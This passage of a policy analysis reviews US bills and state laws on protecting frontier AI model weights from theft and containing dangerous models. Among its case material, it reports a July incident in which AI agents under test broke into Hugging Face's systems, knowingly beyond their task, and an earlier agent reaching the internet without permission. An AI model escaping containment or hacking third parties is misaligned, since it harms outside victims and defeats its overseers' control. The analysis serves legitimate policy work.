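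### NSA guidance against the theft of AI

In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would order the NSA's AI Security Center to write a "playbook" for protecting the most dangerous AI systems from states and other well-funded thieves. Senator Todd Young introduced a similar bill that November. The legislation tracker Congress.wiki shows no progress on Young's bill since then.

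However, Congress has already enacted much of the idea. Section 6601 of the 2026 NDAA (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025) requires the NSA to develop and publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary. It may share the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Developers do not have to follow it, and those without cleared staff may never see the most useful parts.

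Section 6601 sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress. LaHood's bill would require a progress report after 90 days and a final report after 270, with a public version. If Congress had enacted those terms along with the NDAA, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026. In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on AI supply chain risks, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarizes. The guidance covers risks such as poisoned data and third-party services, and seems aimed as much at organizations that use AI as at those that build it. It therefore probably does not fulfill section 6601, though the NSA may have shared classified guidance that comes closer.

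The bill would also direct the NSA to identify which levels of security, if any, would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The agency would have to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government setting, including how the project would vet staff and protect model weights. To prepare, the agency would visit developers' facilities and work with a federally funded research center that has studied the problem, a description that fits RAND. Under the bill, identifying those security levels wouldn't authorize any regulation or enforcement.

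That analysis is the best remaining reason to pass the bill, because companies cannot reach SL5 alone and Congress has no official estimate of what the government would have to contribute. LaHood's definition of theft is also broader than the one in section 6601. It includes the "exploitation of public interfaces", which could cover distillation, and it also applies to thieves who do not work for a state. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January unless Congress adds them to another bill. If members want only the deadlines, a short amendment to section 6601 would be enough.

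### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the GAO audit how well developers protect model weights and would create a network of security test facilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it with four colleagues in June as a discussion draft, which FedScoop explains is a bill that nobody has formally introduced yet.

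For the audit in Section 321, GAO would report on the measures that protect model weights, whether they are sufficient, and the security of open-source software, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary mentions no new right for GAO to enter developers' premises or read their records. Without one, GAO would depend on the companies' cooperation. A committee could request this kind of audit now, without a new law. Whether the measures are sufficient depends on the attacker, and asking GAO to judge developers against RAND's security levels would specify which attackers to consider.

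Section 401 would require the Energy Department and NIST to set up test facilities with the national laboratories and private companies. They would develop repeatable tests, give priority to finding security weaknesses and hold hackathons. In the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also has a title on voluntary standards and testbeds. Such facilities would help smaller developers that can't afford their own, although the House draft generally requires users to reimburse the laboratories. As described, the facilities would test AI systems but not the networks where developers keep them. Congress could make them more useful for secure development by having them build mock data centers and containment systems for outside teams to attack.

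The 2026 NDAA also has two similar provisions. Section 224 authorizes research institutes for AI in national security. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) predicts that these institutes could build test facilities for military AI, though Apollo sells its expertise in such testing and so has a reason to be enthusiastic. Section 1534 promotes "sandbox environments", but these are mainly for Pentagon staff to learn about and experiment with AI, and have little to do with containing a dangerous model.

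The House draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and they could give the center far less. The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, which would make it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry it examines. CISA would give grants to the maintainers of critical open-source software, and large developers would have to give those maintainers access to their models for security work. This could indirectly protect developers, because their own systems use a lot of open-source code.

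The draft would also impose requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish and follow a plan that covers the security of their weights, and hire an auditor licensed by CAISSI. They would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would block state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years. Civil society groups and Democrats immediately objected to this, according to Cybersecurity Dive. California's requirement to follow a published security plan would probably be blocked, so the federal requirement would need to be at least as strong for the exchange to improve security.

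### Safe harbors

A safe harbor can influence even developers that want nothing from the Pentagon, since almost every company would like fewer lawsuits. Clinton, whose alliance represents industry, calls liability protection the strongest way to change companies' behavior and would reserve it for cases where people outside the company could be harmed most. He proposes protecting AI companies that adopt recognized practices for security and adversarial testing. His model is the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security reviews antiterrorism products and can limit the seller's liability if one fails in an attack.

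Other laws offer weaker protection. Since 2018, Ohio businesses that reasonably follow a recognized security framework have been able to use that as a defense in data breach lawsuits. Since 2021, federal health officials deciding on a fine have had to consider whether the organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous year, though they can still impose the fine if it did.

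The case for a safe harbor is that it gives developers a clear benchmark to meet in exchange for legal protection. Today, a developer doesn't know which precautions a court would consider reasonable, and may spend its money on lawyers instead of engineers. A safe harbor also costs the Treasury little, and it gives companies a reason to let outsiders verify their security, because they need proof that they qualify.

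Granting immunity to developers that meet a security benchmark can weaken security if the benchmark is too easy. Suppose a developer expects to pay $150 million a year in damages for security failures, and could reduce this to $30 million by spending $100 million a year on strong defenses. It buys the defenses, because they lower its total cost to $130 million. Congress then grants immunity to any developer that passes a written checklist, which costs $10 million a year. The developer passes the checklist, drops the strong defenses and saves $120 million a year. Failures become more likely, and the victims pay for them. If the checklist had required the strong defenses, the developer would have kept them and paid $100 million a year in total.

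The House draft sets a weak benchmark for auditors, who would judge whether a developer had reached an "acceptable" level of protection against catastrophe. The draft defines "acceptable" as enough protection to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. If another $300 million of security would cut that chance to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall by $40 billion, but the developer wouldn't have to spend the money to meet the definition. The draft doesn't give developers immunity for passing this test, and a later version should not do so without changing the definition.

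It does give immunity to the auditors, who could not be sued for losses caused by a model they had audited. This is sensible in one respect, because few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, and leaves CAISSI's power to revoke licenses as the main check on careless audits. A cap on damages that didn't protect auditors who ignored obvious warnings would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

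Liability protection is also better at encouraging containment than at preventing theft. A company that another developer's model breaks into knows what happened and can sue, but if a spy copies a model's weights and a foreign agency later uses them in an attack, the victims may never be able to trace the attack to the stolen model. A developer that expects no lawsuit over theft gains little from immunity, so a safe harbor would do less for weight security than a purchasing condition or a binding rule. Congress could still make weight security a condition of protection from other lawsuits. To get protection for containment failures, a developer would have to show that an outside team had tried to steal its weights and that it had fixed the weaknesses the team found.

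## Bills that would make security practices binding

The leading bills on frontier AI in early December 2026 were the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Developers could not opt out of these bills' requirements, whereas they can ignore a safe harbor or decline to sell to the Pentagon. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one.

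### The three main bills

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act draft. The bill kept the draft's core provisions on overseeing frontier developers, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not joined the new version, though she says they are still talking. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

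| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models, which the July version defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models | The most advanced models |
| Binding federal requirement | No binding safety standards | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
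| Who can stop a release | The government | The secretary of commerce | The government, by withholding approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Main gap in protecting weights | A developer may be able to comply with a weak plan of its own | Most duties start after 18 months | Approval comes at release, when the weights may have existed for months |

The July version of FRONTIER gives some idea of how its duties might work. A company would have become a frontier developer as soon as it started training a large enough model, counting the computing used in the original training run and in any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This matters for security because the duties could begin before release. The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks,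 submit to outside audits and notify a new under secretary in the Commerce Department of any critical safety incident, according to a statement from Trahan published by Capitol Releases. They would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* lists unauthorized access to a model, changes to it and its theft first among critical incidents.

SAFE goes further. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. Developers would have to report incidents and disclose how they use AI to automate their own research, and could face civil penalties. They would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would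 in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

They call SAFE the strongest of the three, and it is the strongest on testing. But ten evaluators at each of six companies, at $250,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $15 million a year, more than the entire budget of the Commerce Department's current testing center. The evaluators would also be testing models rather than inspecting networks, so they would have no reason to ask who could copy a model's weights unless the government-set standards covered protecting them.

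MONITOR would make approval a legal condition of release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the administration's present approach. Licensing would give a regulator strong leverage, because it could refuse approval until the developer had fixed its security. But a developer that kept its best model for internal use would not need a license. In September, Schiff favored requiring independent monitors inside every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Monitors with access to the research network could cover models kept for internal use.

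### Warner's bill and the shutdown bill

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which would give the NSA's AI Security Center access to each frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no maximum. At that minimum, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, or less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

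Warner's bill does not require a model to pass any test. The NSA would offer "voluntary security guidance", and the developer could release the model after 21 days whatever the NSA had found. A new board at NIST would make nonbinding recommendations on cybersecurity measures and ways to assess the risk from employees. Before taking enforcement action, the attorney general must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, so a company could release first, wait for the notice, and comply without a fine. If it had published the weights, withdrawing the model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

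Giving the NSA access could make frontier models easier to steal. If the agency received its own copy of every model, a foreign intelligence service could steal all of them from one place, and the NSA has lost valuable tools before. Letting NSA staff work on the developer's machines would avoid this, and the bill's wording, "make available", seems to allow it.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it can halt a model within 35 seconds, so the leading companies could probably comply easily. The requirement would help with containment but do little about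 theft, because a developer's switch does not work on a stolen copy running in someone else's data center.

### What the companies would be spared

OpenAI set out its own plan for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out three weaknesses. First, the plan requires assessment before release only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so an understaffed CAISI could not keep up with every new model. Second, it relies on private assessors, an industry that hardly exists yet. With about five frontier companies to assess, the government might do the job faster and more independently. Third, it calls for liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, but gives no workable standard. Under this plan, OpenAI would avoid government-run assessments and would not yet know what it could be sued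 for. The company has also asked for more funding for CAISI, which would help with the first weakness.

Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

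The court requirement would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department took two of its models off the market without going to a judge first. Anthropic's long fight with the Pentagon also gives it good reason to want a judge involved. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is a very high standard for security failures. If a developer carelessly let 400 people copy its weights, the government would still struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. A better rule would let officials impose a short pause on their own authority and require a judge's approval to extend it.

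### What state laws require, and why preemption matters

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's is the most important for security so far. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan that describes how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published plans.

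California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. In California, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report it under that heading until someone was hurt. The July version of FRONTIER was probably stricter, because three of its four triggers required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

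Whether these duties survived would depend on preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws aimed at AI development for three years. Roll Call described it as federalizing the three states' laws. Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place. A separate draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would have overridden state AI laws, established a duty of care and created a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington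 block unsafe models*).

Companies want preemption because complying with many different laws is expensive. This argument is weaker than usual for weight security, because a developer keeps its weights on the same network whichever state its customers live in, so it can meet the strictest rule once and satisfy the rest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The argument for preemption is stronger for reporting, because a security team dealing with a theft should not have to fill in several different forms in the first three days. California's law partly solves this problem by letting the state accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

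States also provide a second enforcer. A federal regulator that needs developers to cooperate on testing may be slow to fine them, and the White House may not want them fined. A state attorney general doesn't depend on that cooperation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in carrying out its law could also influence policy elsewhere. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of SAFE, wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Leaving state laws in place may therefore win some Republican votes and lose others.

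### The argument for mandates

The argument for binding rules is roughly that Congress should impose security duties on developers because a stolen or escaped model can seriously harm people outside the company, and developers will protect against this too little unless the law makes them. The argument also depends on the government being able to write duties that an inspector can check, and on those duties preventing more harm than enforcing them would cause.

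The break-in at Hugging Face supports the claim about harm as it applies to escapes. As it applies to theft, the claim is convincing only for the few models whose dangerous abilities are still rare. This is a reason for a threshold like the one in the July version of FRONTIER.

Developers are more likely to do too little on some kinds of protection than on others. On weight security, the six leading companies could show evidence of keeping less than half of their 2023 promises, and the September accord may not cover theft. On containment, OpenAI made large changes within weeks of the break-in, though no law required them. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". This argument is most persuasive for theft, because a company can hide a theft or fail to notice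 it.

Competition is another reason for a mandate. Suppose a security program costs $300 million and delays each new model by a month, and falling a month behind rivals costs a developer $500 million in sales. A developer that adopts the program alone loses $800 million. If the law makes every developer adopt it, nobody falls behind and each loses only $300 million. A company could therefore sincerely support a rule while refusing to take the same measure on its own. However, an American rule might not reach foreign developers, and if they gained a month on American companies, part of the $500 million loss would return.

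The government can write duties that an inspector can check for the lower security levels. An assessor can count how many people have access to the weights, check whether staff log in with hardware keys, and hire a team to try to steal a dummy model. SL5 duties can't yet be checked this way, so a sensible mandate would start near SL3 and rise as better hardware became available. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers want the government, not the companies, to set the standards, but the companies' engineers could still comment on drafts.

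The drawbacks are the hardest part to judge. The expense is a minor problem for companies this large. A bigger risk is that officials could use the power to block models to punish a company they dislike, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. But the government already has informal power over releases, and it uses secret criteria and offers no clear way to appeal. In August several senators, including Warner and Schiff, wrote that a "rigorous, predictable" review process needs a statute (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A law with published standards and a right to appeal could make retaliation harder than it is now, but one that simply let the secretary of commerce block any model he considered dangerous would make it easier.

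### Whether existing laws are enough

At the House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate" before considering new ones. He mentioned fraud and theft laws and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. His question is fair, and the July break-in is a good case for answering it.

The hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Johnson reports that in many of the recent cases, nobody had asked or encouraged the agent to break in. OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but an AI agent is not a legal person. A company normally commits a crime through the acts and intentions of its employees, and no employee is known to have intended this attack.

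Prosecutors might answer that OpenAI deliberately ignored the danger, because in May its staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But running a badly contained test is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. A prosecution would be unlikely to succeed on the public evidence, though internal emails could change that.

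Victims can sue under the same law, but they also have to show a violation, and the law bars suits over negligent software design. That exclusion could cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI. Hugging Face could instead sue for ordinary negligence under state law. Neil Chilson, who argued at the hearing for using existing laws, said the law can require people who run AI systems to take "reasonable care". Negligence law does require that, but a court rules only after someone has suffered harm and sued, often years later, and many states limit claims for purely financial losses.

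Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the hacking law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. If the amendment required no fault, a developer with excellent containment could be prosecuted after one unlucky test, and would have a strong reason to hide the incident. It would be better to require recklessness, meaning that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The May warning would then be important evidence, and an escape through a flaw nobody had suspected would not be a crime.

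Existing law does even less about careless protection of model weights. When a spy steals a model, hacking and trade secret laws treat the developer as the victim. They punish the thief, if caught, but do not require the developer to secure the model. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer had lied about its security, but not if it had said nothing. Burlison and Chilson are right that agencies could do more with existing laws, especially against false claims, but those laws leave a real gap.

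### Whether the rules would be out of date

Burlison also objected that a rule might take two or three years to write, and that the technology would look entirely different by then. How serious this objection is depends on what the rule specifies.

A law could cap the data leaving a weight storage network at 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would then need 50 days to copy a model compressed to 500 gigabytes. If researchers found a way to compress the same model to 100 gigabytes, the thief would need only 10 days, and the developer would still be obeying the law. Congress could instead require that copying a usable version of the model take at least 50 days, and tell NIST to update the method of calculation. The cap would then fall to 2 gigabytes a day without a new law.

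Computing thresholds have the same problem. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a law with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do or "could be modified" to do. That definition would stay useful longer, but it is so vague that small developers could not be sure whether the law covered them. Congress could use the computing threshold as a default and let the regulator add or remove models by name after testing them.

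Other duties need little updating as models change, such as reporting a theft within 72 hours, admitting an inspector or keeping records of who accessed the weights. A general duty of care, as in the September Senate draft, also adapts easily, but a developer may find out what it required only after losing a lawsuit.

Duties that an agency can update also have drawbacks. Federal rulemaking usually requires public notice and comment and often takes more than a year. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to state clearly what the regulator may change. An agency can also loosen a rule, as the Pentagon did when it suspended its certification program. Congress could guard against that by setting minimum requirements in the statute and allowing the regulator only to tighten them.

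Burlison's objection does apply to part of SAFE. The secretary of commerce's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but developers don't need 18 months to start reporting thefts, so Congress could make that duty take effect within weeks.

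### A theft before release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 June. On 10 April, a foreign intelligence service uses an administrator's stolen password to copy the weights from the research network. The developer discovers the theft on 24 April.

Under MONITOR, the developer might not yet have applied for approval when the theft happened. The law would have helped only if the regulator had required good security during training for approval, and the company had fixed its logins in advance to avoid a refusal. Outside testers who examined the model in May could accurately describe what had been stolen.

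If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July terms, its duties would already apply to the developer in March. An auditor might have found the weak login the previous year, if the audit covered the research network. The developer would have to report the theft by 27 April, which would give the government time to warn likely targets. But without a binding federal standard, a developer whose own plan let administrators log in with only a password might not have broken any federal rule.

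SAFE offers the best chance of preventing the theft, once its 18 months have passed. By then, the government could have required stronger logins, and its evaluators would already be working on site. Its liability rule probably would not apply, because it covers a model's unintended actions, and a spy who uses a stolen model to attack a power company intends the attack. The developer could still face a civil penalty if the regulator had written a security standard and the developer had broken it.

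The narrower proposals would do even less in this case. Warner's bill would give the NSA access by 11 May, a month after the theft, and reporting the incident would be voluntary. The shutdown bill would let the developer turn off its own copy, but not the stolen one.

All three main bills would also let the government stop the June release, but this could make matters worse. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, blocking its release would keep it from banks and hospitals that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, while the thieves kept using their copy. After a theft, the regulator might need to get the model to defenders sooner than the developer had planned.
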